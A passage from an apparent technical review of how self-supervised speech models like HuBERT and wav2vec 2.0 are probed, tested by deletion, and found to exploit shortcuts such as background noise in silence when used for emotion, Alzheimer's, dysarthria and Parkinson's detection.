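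Earlier evidence had left the question open. Probes can also predict a word's part of speech or aspects of its meaning, but sound alone could explain this, because the sounds identify the word and the word largely determines both. Huo and Dunbar cite a study in which synonyms had much less similar vectors than words that sound nearly alike, which suggests that sound dominates. However, a similarity score computed over all 768 numbers in a vector can miss information held in a small part of it.

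### Training the probe and subtracting the phonemes

To train a probe, researchers run recordings through the model, save the vectors from one layer and label each frame using a time-aligned transcript. The model itself stays fixed. Huo and Dunbar used a linear probe, which turns a frame's vector h into a probability for every word k:

p(k | h) = exp(wₖ · h + bₖ) / Σⱼ exp(wⱼ · h + bⱼ)

Each word has its own list of 768 weights, wₖ, and a constant, bₖ. Training adjusts them to give the correct word a high probability in the training examples, and the researchers then measure accuracy on frames they had held back. The data came from a section of LibriSpeech with 8,217 different words. With a category added for silence, even this simple probe has 6.3 million weights.

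The next step was to remove the phonemes, a method called residualisation. Huo and Dunbar rescaled the vectors so that each of the 768 numbers had a mean of zero and a variance of one. They then fitted a regression that predicts a frame's vector from its phoneme and kept only the part that the regression got wrong:

r = h − Wy, where W minimises Σ ‖h − Wy‖² + α‖W‖²

Here y is a list with a 1 for the frame's phoneme and 0 for all the others. The second term keeps the weights small, but α was at most 1, so Wy is very nearly the average vector for that phoneme. Suppose each vector had only two numbers, the average "k" was (2, 1), and a "k" frame in "call" was (2.5, 0.4). The residual would be (0.5, −0.6), which is how this "k" differs from the average one.

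Neighbouring sounds can account for part of that difference because, as Choi and colleagues showed, a frame's vector also contains information about the sounds before and after it. Huo and Dunbar therefore repeated the subtraction with averages for pairs of phonemes and for triphones (a phoneme together with both of its neighbours). They left out of the averages cases where the phoneme, pair or triphone contained a complete word, such as the single vowel of "a", since subtracting those would also have removed the word.

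Subtracting single phonemes barely changed the results. Accuracy was low at the end of the convolutional encoder and peaked at a little over 90%, in layers 9 and 10 of HuBERT and layers 7 and 8 of wav2vec 2.0. Subtracting triphones substantially lowered accuracy in the peak layers for words of three to six phonemes, but it stayed well above the 50.3% achievable by always guessing the most common word for each triphone.

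The subtraction did not remove all the phoneme information. In HuBERT's layer 9, a phoneme probe's accuracy fell from 86% to 28%, which is still above the 11.6% from always guessing the most common phoneme. Most of the leftover information seems to come from leaving out one-phoneme words, because including them brought phoneme accuracy below 16% in layers 1 to 10 of both models. In HuBERT's convolutional encoder, the subtraction raised phoneme accuracy from 46% to 78%. The procedure uses the correct label to decide what to subtract, so it can leave a trace of it. Still, the leftover phoneme information is about the same across the middle layers while word accuracy varies a lot, which suggests that the two probes rely on different information.

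A more serious alternative is that the residual contains phonemes from further away. A probe could identify a long word from sounds three or four places from the current frame, even if the model had no representation of the word itself. Choi and colleagues found almost no information about sounds even two places away, which counts against this, but they looked for phonetic features such as voicing, not whole sequences. Huo and Dunbar accept that the model may combine enough context to identify a word without forming a representation of it that is the same in every sentence. They also don't report whether frames from the same recording could appear in both the training and the test data. If they could, the probe's task may have been easier than its accuracy suggests.

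Huo and Dunbar also ran a test without a word probe, using an existing method to split recordings into word-like pieces and sort them into groups without labels. They then measured how much the pronunciations within each group differed, on a scale where 0 means they all match. With the original settings, subtracting phonemes from HuBERT's layer 9 improved the score from 0.508 to 0.463, while subtracting triphones worsened it to 0.556, probably because local sound sequences help to locate word boundaries. The improvement has little practical value, since anyone who has the phoneme labels needed for the subtraction hardly needs to discover the words. But it supports the idea that these vectors contain word information beyond the current phoneme. The experiment doesn't show whether that information includes meaning.

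### When the probe learns the task itself

A recording contains everything a listener needs to recognise the words, so a powerful enough classifier could learn to identify them from the raw audio samples. Its success would show only that the samples are a recording of speech. Similarly, a probe's high accuracy on any layer of a model may reflect what the probe learned from its labels rather than how the model organises speech.

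Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a check in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They worked with ELMo, a text model, and probes that label each word with one of 45 parts of speech. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random label. "Call" might always get label 17 and "tomorrow" label 3, whatever the sentence. A probe can only learn these labels by memorising them word by word. The difference between the two scores is the probe's selectivity:

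selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A linear probe scored 97.2% on parts of speech and 71.2% on the random labels, a difference, or selectivity, of 26.0. A small neural network with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5. The network could have got most of its accuracy by memorising, a difference between the probes that their part-of-speech scores alone don't reveal. Reducing its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised selectivity to 16.6 and barely lowered its accuracy. Dropout, the most common way to restrain such probes, did not reliably raise selectivity.

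The choice of layer can also depend on whether probes are compared by accuracy or selectivity. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that individual words are easier to identify from the first layer, which helps the probe memorise.

Control tasks have also been criticised. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that they don't resemble language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control task it always has the same label, so a probe does best by simply memorising the label for each word. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that success on random labels depends only on the probe. The probe it tested scored 74.48% on a control task and so looked unselective, although other tests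 in the paper suggested otherwise. A representation that makes words easy to identify will raise any probe's control score. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes measuring how briefly the labels can be described to someone who has the vectors. This penalises probes that need a lot of data or a complicated rule to reach their accuracy.

For speech, the best reply so far is to run a weak probe alongside a strong one. Tanibata and colleagues did this in their study of how HuBERT develops during training. Their main probe had a hidden layer of 256 units, but the shift of phoneme information towards higher layers also appeared with a linear one. Liu, Yeh and Glass (2024), in *Revisiting Self-Supervised Learning of Speech Representation from a Mutual Information Perspective*, explain what the probe's loss measures:

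I(Z; Y) ≥ H(Y) − E[−log q(y | z)]

The information that the vectors Z contain about the labels Y is at least H(Y), the uncertainty about the labels before seeing the vectors, minus the probe's average loss in predicting the labels. A bad probe can therefore only underestimate the information. With a linear probe, the estimates for phones in the base models were 3.50 bits for wav2vec 2.0, 3.73 for HuBERT and 3.80 for WavLM. Each rose by only 0.02 bits with a three-layer network.

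Huo and Dunbar report no control task with random labels, but a comparison between layers partly substitutes for one. The same probe, with 6.3 million weights, did badly on the convolutional encoder, so its size alone can't explain its success in the later layers. This doesn't rule out memorisation, because Hewitt and Liang's result for ELMo shows that layers can differ in how much they help a probe to memorise.

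### A larger probe can change the winner

The near-perfect agreement between probes in Liu and colleagues' study doesn't carry over to other tasks. *Speech Self-Supervised Representations Benchmarking* (Zaiem, Kemiche and colleagues, 2023) compared nine models on seven tasks, using two classifiers for each. For English audiobooks, the two classifiers ranked the models almost identically, with a rank correlation of 0.97. The correlation was 0.34 for emotion and 0.15 for transcribing Basque, where one classifier's ranking barely predicts the other's.

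For emotion, the small classifier averaged all the frames and applied a linear layer, with about 14,000 weights in the base models. The larger one, a network with 7.3 million weights, could also use the order of the frames. The table gives the percentage of recordings that each combination classified correctly as neutral, happy, sad or angry.

| Input to the classifier | Small classifier | Larger classifier |
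|---|---|---|
| wav2vec 2.0 base | 66.4 | 73.2 |
| wav2vec 2.0 large | 69.3 | 68.4 |
| HuBERT base | 67.5 | 78.2 |
| HuBERT large | 71.3 | 71.5 |
| WavLM base+ | 67.1 | 72.6 |
| WavLM large | 75.3 | 77.4 |
| Spectrogram (no model) | 48.5 | 65.7 |

The large models always beat their base versions with the small classifier, but HuBERT base came first with the larger one. In the base models, the small classifier used only layers above the ninth, and Zaiem and colleagues suspect that it relied on what people said. The larger classifier also used low layers, where cues such as tone of voice are easier to find. When the researchers forced the larger classifier to use the small one's mixture of layers, its average accuracy across four models dropped from 73.3% to 68.6%.

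Zaiem and colleagues conclude that benchmarks should use larger classifiers because small ones favour unnecessarily large models. That makes sense for a developer who wants the best system, but it is less convincing for interpretability. In the bottom row of the table, the larger classifier gained 17 percentage points on plain spectrograms, so it can learn much of the emotion recognition task without any pretrained model. A small classifier is better for finding out what is easy to read from HuBERT itself, but a low score from it doesn't show that the information is missing.

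### Reconstructing the vectors from named properties

Even a well-controlled probe can't show how much of a representation a property accounts for. Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026) could identify the speaker from a single frame of wav2vec 2.0 with 94.5% accuracy at the best layer, and the phone with 70.3%. These accuracies don't show that the speaker accounts for more of the representation, because the two tasks have different numbers of categories and differ in difficulty.

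Their paper, *Beyond Decodability*, therefore turns the probe around. The encoding probe starts from named properties and tries to reconstruct the model's vectors. Shen and colleagues described about 230,000 frames by their acoustics (25 measurements, including pitch and formants), the probabilities of different phones, the speaker's identity, the grammar of the sentence, and a text-based vector for the current word. A regression then predicts the 768 numbers from all of these. The result is the share of variation that the regression fails to explain:

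UV = (sum of squared errors) / (total variation) = 1 − R²

They remove one group of properties, fit the regression again and measure how much UV rises. If it rose from 0.50 to 0.56 without the phone probabilities, phones would contribute 0.06 beyond the other properties. All contributions are on the same scale, and the same variation can't be counted for both of two correlated properties.

In the pretrained wav2vec 2.0, removing the speaker's identity made less difference than removing acoustics or phones, although the speaker was easier to decode. The contrast was sharper in a version that Shen and colleagues fine-tuned to recognise speakers. A normal probe could still decode phones from its top layers with some success, yet phones contributed almost nothing to the reconstruction. Nearly all the variation in those layers came from the speaker's identity. A probe can use a faint but consistent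 signal, so it can be highly accurate for a property that has little effect on the vectors.

The encoding probe also bears on whether models represent words. Adding word vectors to a regression that already had the phone probabilities improved the reconstruction, and adding grammatical information improved it further. But the phone probabilities describe only the current moment, while knowing the word also reveals the neighbouring sounds. Some of the word vectors' contribution may therefore come from information about neighbouring phonemes, a problem Huo and Dunbar tried to solve with triphones.

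Comparisons between properties depend on how many numbers describe each one. When Shen and colleagues cut the word vectors from 100 numbers to 25, the vectors kept only about 57% of their contribution. They consider it safer to compare the same property across models than to compare different properties. Like an ordinary probe, the encoding probe finds only statistical associations. A property can account for much of a vector and still have no effect on what a classifier does with it.

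### Phonemes, silence and arithmetic

Some of the most informative probing studies build the control into the choice of sounds. Martin and colleagues tested whether HuBERT represents phonemes as well as phones by comparing words like "speak", "beak" and "peak". The "p" in "speak" lacks the puff of air heard in "peak" and sounds similar to the "b" in "beak". A phonetic probe had to group "speak" with "beak", while a phonemic probe had to group it with "peak".

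The phonemic probe could have succeeded just by detecting an "s" before the sound. To prevent this, Martin and colleagues added a third category of words, in which an "s" comes before some other consonant, and the probe had to distinguish these too. They used recordings of one speaker saying about 36,000 real and invented words. Both probes were almost perfect throughout HuBERT's transformer layers. However, they were also close to perfect in the middle layers of a HuBERT trained on sounds other than speech, and better than chance even on a network with random weights.

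Martin and colleagues then reduced the vectors to their strongest directions of variation, keeping just enough to distinguish vowels from consonants without revealing phonemes several places away. This left 16 directions for the normal HuBERT, which now did better than both comparison models. In its early transformer layers, the phonemic distinction was clearer than the phonetic one. Training on speech therefore seems to make phonemes prominent, while much of the near-perfect accuracy on the full vectors came from their having hundreds of numbers. Some doubt remains because the two comparison models also did better on the phonemic task than on the phonetic one, which the researchers had not expected. They suggest that their one speaker may pronounce the p in "speak" and the b in "beak" less alike than usual.

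In *Silence is Sweeter Than Speech*, Feng, Hsu and Lee (2022) asked where in a recording HuBERT stores information about the speaker. They divided each recording into ten equal parts, gave each part a learned weight and trained a linear classifier to identify the speaker. The last part, which also contained the most silence, contributed the most, and it still did after they shuffled the parts.

They then inserted a stretch of silence one tenth as long as the recording, and trained the classifier on one part at a time. With the silence at the end, the classifier identified the speaker 53.6% of the time from the silent part alone, compared with 35–43% from any part with speech. The inserted silence contains no voice, so the transformer must have moved information about the speaker there from the rest of the recording. Some of that information seems to have left its original place, because accuracy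 for the first spoken part fell from 41.8% without inserted silence to 33.7% when the silence came first.

Explanations that highlight a moment in a recording can mislead. If a heat map over HuBERT's frames highlights a pause, a doctor might conclude that the patient's hesitation affected the score. The classifier could instead be using information about the sound of the patient's voice contained in the vectors for the pause.

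The third study found a structure in the vectors that doesn't depend on training a probe. In *[b] = [d] - [t] + [p]*, Choi, Yeo and colleagues (2026) tested whether speech sounds can be added and subtracted. The sounds [d] and [t] both involve the tongue behind the upper teeth, but the vocal folds vibrate for [d]. The same difference separates [b] from [p], which both use the lips. If a model represents voicing as a fixed direction, then:

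vector[b] ≈ vector[d] − vector[t] + vector[p]

If two numbers described each consonant, one for voicing and one for use of the lips, [d] would be (1, 0), [t] would be (0, 0) and [p] would be (0, 1). Subtracting [t] from [d] leaves (1, 0), which is voicing alone, and adding [p] gives (1, 1), which is [b], a voiced sound made with the lips. The large models that Choi and colleagues used have vectors of 1,024 numbers and were trained without labels for voicing or use of the lips.

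An analogy counted as successful if the calculated vector was closer to real examples of [b] than randomly chosen other sounds were, though not as close as [b]s from different recordings are to one another. The lower limit is lenient because the random sound may be a vowel. Even so, analogies computed from spectrograms never succeeded, and those computed from another standard set of acoustic features succeeded only 19% of the time. On 236 sets of four English sounds, the success rate was 94% for HuBERT, 92% for WavLM and 61% for wav2vec 2.0, each at its best layer. On recordings from 95 other languages, WavLM still reached 93%, but HuBERT dropped to 45% and wav2vec 2.0 to 39%. All three models were trained only on English, and about two thirds of the analogies from other languages included a sound that English lacks.

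Choi and colleagues also trained a vocoder, a network that turns WavLM's vectors back into sound, to hear the effect of each direction. Adding more of the voicing direction to a [b] made the vocal folds start vibrating gradually earlier, and subtracting it made them start gradually later. Adding the direction for lip rounding to the vowel in "see" lowered its resonances, as rounding the lips does, although English has no such vowel. *Phone Segmentation and Recognition through Phonological Activation Mapping* (2026) has since used such directions to divide recordings into phones and identify them.

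The directions are just differences between averages, so the worry about powerful probes hardly applies here. The resynthesis goes further than probing because it changes the vectors and measures a result. But a vocoder trained for the purpose produces that result, so it doesn't show whether a Parkinson's detector built on WavLM uses voicing.

### From decodable to used

For the simplest kind of classifier, it is possible to calculate whether a decodable property affects the output. Suppose the score is w · h + b, where h is the averaged vector for a recording, and a property such as breathiness lies along a direction d of length 1. Deleting the property means subtracting the part of h that lies along d:

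h′ = h − (d · h) d

The score then changes by −(w · d)(d · h). If the recording's breathiness value, d · h, is 2 and w · d is 0.15, deleting breathiness lowers the score by 0.3. When w · d is zero, breathiness has no effect on any score, even if a probe can detect it perfectly.

When more layers come between the deletion and the output, researchers have to run the rest of the network to see the deletion's effect. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) did this in *Amnesic Probing* with BERT, a text model. They trained a linear probe for a property, removed the directions it used, and repeated this with new probes on what was left until the probes could no longer detect the property. They then checked whether BERT could still predict words.

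A probe of BERT could detect the beginning of a phrase with 85% accuracy, while always giving the more common answer would have been right 59% of the time. Yet deleting this information left BERT's word accuracy almost unchanged, moving it from 94.0% to 94.2%. Deleting part-of-speech information reduced it from 94.1% to 61.9%. Across six properties, probe accuracy did not predict how much deleting a property reduced word accuracy.

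Deleting anything from a vector can do damage, so Elazar and colleagues also removed the same number of random directions. For parts of speech, the random deletion left accuracy at 89.7%, so most of the damage came from losing part-of-speech information. The comparison was less clear for grammatical relations between words. Removing them meant deleting 738 of BERT's 768 directions, which left accuracy at 7.1%, but deleting 738 random directions left it at only 12.3%. They also gave the deleted labels back to the model and retrained its output layer. If that restores performance, the deletion probably didn't remove much else that mattered.

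*Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) later found that the deletion method itself is imprecise and that two newer methods do better on both checks. One of them, LEACE, makes the smallest change to the vectors that stops any linear probe from finding the property. But *A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models* (2026) found that LEACE generalises poorly on HuBERT. Directions that distinguish one group of speakers don't necessarily distinguish another, and with some methods, the speaker directions also contained phonetic information. Deleting speaker information from a new patient's recording might therefore leave some of it behind and remove some phonetic information too.

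A deletion that has no effect is also hard to interpret, because the model may recover the same information from layers that the researchers left unchanged. *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* (2026) reduces this risk by deleting information from all the tested layers at once. It studied language models that take speech as input and found that deleting the information about the text made their performance collapse, while deleting an equally large random part of their representations had little effect.

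The gap between decodable and used information is clearest for emotion and tone of voice, which matter more for judging people. *Separating Decision-Rule Misalignment from Readout-Coverage Limitations in Speech Language Models* (2026) examined emotion information that a probe could find but that lay outside the directions the output layer reads. Replacing it with the corresponding information from another recording rarely changed the model's answer. *Represented but Ignored* (2026) reports that speech language models express only part of the decodable information about tone of voice in their answers. When the researchers added the direction for one category to the vectors, the answers shifted towards that category. Strengthening the information can therefore influence the output, even though the model normally makes little use of it. These models are much larger than a classifier on top of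 HuBERT and work differently, so the results give a reason to test such classifiers but do not predict what the tests would find.

Deletion also works on a single recording, which makes it more useful for individual decisions than a probe's average accuracy. Suppose the woman's Parkinson's score fell from 0.8 to 0.4 when a developer deleted breathiness from her vectors, but stayed near 0.8 after many random deletions of the same size. That would be decent evidence that the detector used something closely tied to breathiness in her case. The developer would still have to check that the deletion hadn't also removed her age, her sex or the sound of the room, which can all correlate with breathiness in a small set of patients. The developer would also have to make the deletion in the fine-tuned detector, since a direction from the pretrained model may no longer represent the same thing there.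 Researchers can also delete single features found by sparse autoencoders, which the section on Parkinson's detection covers.

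## Emotion and dementia detectors tested on altered recordings

Researchers can test what a speech classifier relies on by altering the recording and checking whether the classifier still gets the right answer. For example, they can have a different voice say the same words, or cut out everything the speaker said. This method, called input corruption, doesn't require examining the classifier's vectors. Researchers have used it to show that emotion models that receive only sound get much of their accuracy from the words. They also found that a wav2vec 2.0 model distinguished people with Alzheimer's disease from healthy people with 98.9% accuracy using recordings with all the speech removed.

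### Keeping the words and replacing the voice

Many emotion models rate speech on three scales instead of sorting it into categories such as anger and joy. Arousal runs from calm to excited, valence from unpleasant to pleasant, and dominance from submissive to in control. In *Dawn of the Transformer Era in Speech Emotion Recognition*, Wagner, Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned seven versions of wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT to predict all three. They trained the models on 62 hours of podcast clips from the MSP-Podcast collection, which human raters had scored on seven-point scales.

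They measured success with the concordance correlation coefficient:

CCC = 2ρσₓσᵧ / (σₓ² + σᵧ² + (μₓ − μᵧ)²)

Here ρ is the ordinary correlation between the predictions and the ratings, σₓ and σᵧ are their standard deviations, and μₓ and μᵧ are their averages. The CCC is 1 if the predictions equal the ratings. If the predictions correlate perfectly with the ratings and have the same average but vary only half as much, the CCC is 0.8. It is also lower if the predictions are always too high or too low.

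The best wav2vec 2.0 model, a large one whose pretraining had included telephone calls, scored 0.745 for arousal and 0.635 for valence. An earlier system that Wagner and colleagues cite had the same arousal score but only 0.377 for valence. Almost all the progress was in valence, which is easier to predict from text than from tone of voice, so the models might have been picking up the words.

To test this, the researchers had a text-to-speech program read transcripts of the test clips in a neutral voice, so that a sentence would sound the same whether the original speaker had shouted it or laughed while saying it. The model still scored 0.426 for valence on the synthetic speech. The large HuBERT model dropped from 0.636 to 0.465. The comparison is slightly uneven, because transcripts existed for only 55% of the test set, while the scores for real speech cover all of it.

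Other models could barely predict valence from the synthetic speech. A large wav2vec 2.0 model pretrained only on audiobooks fell from 0.421 on real speech to 0.045 on synthetic speech, and one pretrained on 128 languages fell from 0.359 to 0.031. A conventional network without pretraining fell from 0.248 to −0.003. In general, the models that predicted valence well from real speech also did well on synthetic speech, which suggests that their advantage comes from the words.

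Triantafyllopoulos, Wagner and colleagues (2022), in *Probing Speech Emotion Recognition Transformers for Linguistic Knowledge*, repeated the experiment on the whole test set with the best wav2vec 2.0 model. They transcribed the clips with a speech recogniser and used a different synthesiser to read out the transcripts. They also tested a frozen version of the model, in which they trained only the added output layer. The table shows the CCC for each version.

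| Model and input | Arousal | Valence | Dominance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned, real speech | 0.745 | 0.635 | 0.634 |
| Fine-tuned, synthetic speech | 0.041 | 0.386 | 0.048 |
| Frozen, real speech | 0.696 | 0.400 | 0.592 |
| Frozen, synthetic speech | 0.014 | 0.015 | 0.024 |

The scores for real speech come from Wagner and colleagues. Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues reprint them, but seem to have swapped valence and dominance.

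The fine-tuned model kept about 60% of its valence score even though the recogniser got 34.7% of the words wrong, so a model that seems to judge tone was partly judging words. It kept almost none of its arousal score, as expected if it judges arousal by the voice, since a neutral synthetic voice has no excitement to detect.

The frozen version apparently judged valence by the voice too, perhaps because it used only the pretrained model's last layer, which is a poor source of information about words. The words had little effect on the output until the researchers fine-tuned the transformer.

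### What the model does with "not"

Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues also synthesised short sentences about air travel to see how individual words changed the predictions. On a scale from 0 to 1, negative sentences like "That was a dreadful flight" received an average valence of 0.395, compared with 0.565 for sentences with neutral words such as "commercial" and 0.692 for those with positive words such as "excellent". Only the difference between the negative and neutral sentences was statistically significant. Words like "really" and "somewhat" made little difference.

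Negation lowered the average valence of all three kinds of sentence, but only the drop for neutral sentences, to 0.450, was significant. A drop makes sense for sentences with "excellent", whose average fell to 0.509. Negating a negative sentence should make it more positive, but the average for those sentences fell from 0.395 to 0.372.

This is probably because clips with more negations had slightly lower valence ratings in the training data (a correlation of −0.142). The model seems to have learned to associate "not" with low valence, whatever the word applies to. It also tended to underestimate valence more on real clips with more negations, though the correlation was weak (0.132). Someone who says "no, I don't mind at all" might therefore get a lower valence score than she should.

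### When words and tone disagree

Using the words isn't necessarily a mistake, because the people who rated the podcasts could hear them and were presumably influenced by them. *On the Contribution of Lexical Features to Speech Emotion Recognition* (2025) found that models using only the words can match and sometimes beat acoustic models. But a system that relies on words will go wrong when the tone contradicts them, which is why Wagner and colleagues warn about irony.

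In *Evaluating Emotion Recognition in Spoken Language Models on Emotionally Incongruent Speech*, Corrêa, Lima and colleagues (2025) deliberately made the tone of some recordings contradict the words. Three speech synthesisers each read 104 sentences with happy, sad, angry or neutral content in all four tones. The researchers gave the resulting 1,248 recordings to four language models that accept speech and instructed them to judge only the tone and ignore the meaning.

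When a sentence named an emotion, the models' answers matched the words 80–100% of the time and the tone only 25–29%. Tone and words agree in a quarter of the recordings, so a model that always followed the words would match the tone 25% of the time. The tone therefore had almost no effect on the models' answers, despite the instructions.

Newer language models also have trouble when a speaker's words and voice convey different emotions. Jing and Laban (2026) tested this on existing recordings of acted and spontaneous speech in *Incongruence-Aware Evaluation of Multimodal Speech Emotion Recognition in Audio Large Language Models*. They estimated the emotion in the words with a dictionary and the emotion in the voice with a fine-tuned wav2vec 2.0 model, then measured the gap between the two. The larger the gap, the more errors models such as OpenAI's GPT-audio made when given the audio.

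Classifiers Jing and Laban trained directly on the two sets of estimates did not have this problem, so conflicting signals don't have to cause errors. However, their wav2vec 2.0 model was trained on MSP-Podcast, like the models Wagner and colleagues tested. Its estimate of valence in the voice probably depends partly on the words, which would make some conflicts look smaller than they are.

### Removing the words and keeping the room

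The Pitt corpus, which 543 papers had cited by 2024, is the largest public collection of recordings for research on detecting Alzheimer's disease. Patients and healthy older people describe a drawing of a kitchen scene called "Cookie Theft". One earlier system had reached 94.2% accuracy on the original recordings. But two research competitions, ADReSS and ADReSSo, used versions with reduced noise and equalised volume, and the audio-only systems tested on those versions stayed below 80%.

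Liu, Feng and colleagues (2024) investigated the gap in *Clever Hans Effect Found in Automatic Detection of Alzheimer's Disease through Speech*. Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's unconscious body language. Researchers use the name for models that get the right answers from a shortcut.

The researchers used the timestamps in the transcripts to cut out the silences between stretches of speech. They joined the silences from each recording into one piece and fine-tuned wav2vec 2.0 on the first 35 seconds, with the participant's diagnosis as the label. They did the same for the competition recordings and for a hospital in Shanghai's Mandarin recordings of people describing the same picture. In each case, they trained on four fifths of the recordings and tested on the rest, rotating until they had tested every recording. The table shows the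 percentage of recordings that the models classified correctly.

| Recordings | Full recording | Silence only |
|---|---|---|
| Pitt, original | 97.2 | 98.9 |
| Pitt, noise reduced | 82.0 | 63.1 |
| ADReSS | 80.7 | 56.7 |
| ADReSSo | 77.7 | 61.3 |
| Mandarin, original | 81.0 | 57.3 |
| Mandarin, noise reduced | 80.7 | 58.8 |

The 63.1% is about what a detector would score by always answering "Alzheimer's", since 168 of the 267 people whose Pitt recordings Liu and colleagues selected had a diagnosis of probable or possible Alzheimer's. Reducing the noise seems to have removed nearly everything that made the silences useful.

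The most likely explanation for this result is that the patients' recordings had different background noise from those of the healthy participants, though the paper doesn't establish where the noise came from. HuBERT can move information about a speaker's voice into its vectors for silent frames, as an earlier section described, but it couldn't do so here because the researchers had removed the speech before the recording entered the model. They had also joined the silences together, so the length of individual pauses can't explain the result.

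The effect also appears without wav2vec 2.0. An ordinary classifier using a standard set of 6,373 acoustic measurements reached 87.6% on the Pitt silences but only 55.5% on the Mandarin ones. Liu and colleagues also print spectrograms of one silence from each Pitt group, and the difference is easy to see.

An automatic speech detector found the silences in the competition data, while the Pitt silences came from transcripts and might include breaths or murmurs that the detector would have treated as speech. This weakens the comparison between the two datasets. The noise reduction test is better evidence because it compares the same silences before and after the noise was reduced.

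### From an available shortcut to one that a model uses

Liu and colleagues trained a new model only on silence, so their result shows that the Pitt recordings contain a shortcut, but not that a normal dementia detector uses it. Their model had no speech to learn from and had to rely on whatever else distinguished the two groups. A model trained on full recordings could also use the noise, or it could rely on hesitations or slurred sounds instead.

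A second experiment tests more directly what a trained model does. The researchers fine-tuned wav2vec 2.0 only on the speech of the patients and healthy participants, and it classified 98.1% of them correctly from their own speech. Then, without further training, they gave it only the interviewer's voice from each recording. Its answer matched the participant's diagnosis 83.1% of the time.

The interviewer doesn't have dementia, and the model wasn't trained on interviewers, so it must have used something the interviewer's speech shares with the participant's, most likely the noise and the recording equipment. The model learned this shortcut even though it could have learned to recognise the disease from speech alone.

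Another possible explanation is that interviewers talk differently to people with dementia, perhaps more slowly or with more encouragement. *Recognizing Dementia from Neuropsychological Tests with State Space Models* (2025) found that a model trained only on interviewers' speech did nearly as well as one trained only on participants' speech. But the Pitt model had learned only from participants, so this explanation would require the interviewers to sound like the people they were talking to. In the Mandarin data, accuracy on the interviewer's voice was only 64.1%, and about 59% of those recordings came from healthy people, so any effect of the interviewer's manner there was small.

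The 83.1% doesn't measure how much of the model's accuracy came from the shortcut, since the interviewer may have sat closer to the microphone or further away. Noise reduction gives a better estimate. After the researchers cleaned the full Pitt recordings and trained on them again, accuracy fell from 97.2% to 82%. The same cleaning hardly affected the Mandarin results, so it probably leaves the signs of dementia intact. This suggests the noise accounted for about 15 percentage points of the accuracy. The 82% is still well above guessing, so these recordings seem to contain real signs of the disease.

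Silence can be a sign of dementia, because people with dementia often pause to search for words. *Recognizing Dementia from Neuropsychological Tests* reports that adding silence to the speech improved dementia detection by 10–15%, and attributes the improvement to hesitation. Removing every pause would therefore be a bad way to stop a model from relying on background sound. Developers need to separate the length of the pauses from the room sound recorded during them.

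### Five more clinical datasets

*On using the UA-Speech and TORGO databases* (Schu, Janbakhshi and Kodrasi, 2022) had already reported this problem in UA-Speech, a collection of recordings of healthy speakers and patients with dysarthria. Dysarthria is a group of speech disorders in which people have trouble controlling the muscles they use to speak. The patients' recordings were much noisier, with an estimated signal-to-noise ratio of −7.6 decibels, compared with 3.7 for healthy speakers. A fine-tuned wav2vec 2.0 classified about 95% of the speakers correctly from their speech and 97.6% from the parts of the recordings without speech.

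A frozen wav2vec 2.0 scored only 58.3% on the parts without speech and 54.8% on speech, while always answering "patient" would give 53.6%. Schu and colleagues suggest that frozen representations are less sensitive to noise because the model was pretrained on noisy recordings, but its low score on speech means it may just have been bad at the task.

In *All I Hear is Noise?*, Jouaiti and Ma (2026) carried out a broader audit using five clinical datasets. They ran the recordings through wav2vec 2.0 and trained a separate classifier for each kind of input: the full recording, its first second, and the parts without speech. The table shows the F1 score for each, weighted by group size.

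| Dataset and task | Speakers | First second | Full recording | Silence | Silence, noise reduced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TORGO (dysarthria) | 15 | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.71 |
| DAIC (depression) | 275 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.69 |
| UCLASS (recording site) | 128 | 0.71 | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.66 |
| Neurovoz (Parkinson's) | 112 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.62 |
| MDVR-KCL (Parkinson's) | 37 | 0.54 | 0.74 | 0.46 | 0.54 |

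Models did at least as well on silence as on the full recordings in three of the five datasets. UCLASS contains only people who stutter, so Jouaiti and Ma used it to predict where each recording took place. The score of 0.89 shows that the recording site, a possible shortcut in other datasets, can be identified from silence.

For depression, all three inputs scored 0.74, although 84% of the recordings had no speech in the first second. Only 66 of the 275 people were depressed, so a classifier that always answered "not depressed" would score about 0.66. Neither the silence nor the full recording did much better than that.

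The Parkinson's results are more reassuring. In MDVR-KCL, the score was only 0.46 using silence alone, against 0.74 using the full recording, so the wav2vec 2.0 results show no sign of a shortcut. The score was also lower with silence in Neurovoz, whose creators report using the same equipment and environment for everyone. But at 0.65 it was still above chance for two groups of similar size, so some information may remain in the silence.

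These numbers are all uncertain because the datasets are so small. Jouaiti and Ma tested on about 20% of the speakers, or three people in TORGO and seven in MDVR-KCL. When they replaced wav2vec 2.0 with the 6,373 acoustic measurements, the score on the MDVR-KCL silences was 0.52 in the original recordings and 0.87 after noise reduction. It is hard to see why noise reduction would add that much information about Parkinson's, so chance or a side effect of the processing seems more likely.

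Studies of the same dataset can also disagree. On TORGO, Schu and colleagues found that wav2vec 2.0 classified at most 60% of speakers correctly from any input, while another network reached 71.1% from speech and 100% from the parts of the recordings without speech. They used a different selection of recordings and tested one speaker at a time. The shortcut in TORGO therefore seems real, but it is unclear how easily wav2vec 2.0 learns it.

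Jouaiti and Ma used an automatic detector with a strict threshold for speech, so some weak or slurred speech could have been counted as silence. If so, the classifier might have been detecting the disorder after all. The drop from 0.90 to 0.71 on TORGO after noise reduction suggests that the classifier relied on background noise, but noise reduction could also suppress faint speech.

Like the silence experiment on the Pitt corpus, the audit mainly shows which shortcuts are available to classifiers. The researchers also trained classifiers on the first second of each recording, using 88 standard voice measurements, and tested them on full recordings. The scores ranged from 0.65 to 0.84, so whatever the classifiers learned from the first second also worked on the full recordings. To find out whether a classifier trained on full recordings relies on the noise, the researchers would have to test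 it on silence.

### Shortcuts in the interviewer's questions

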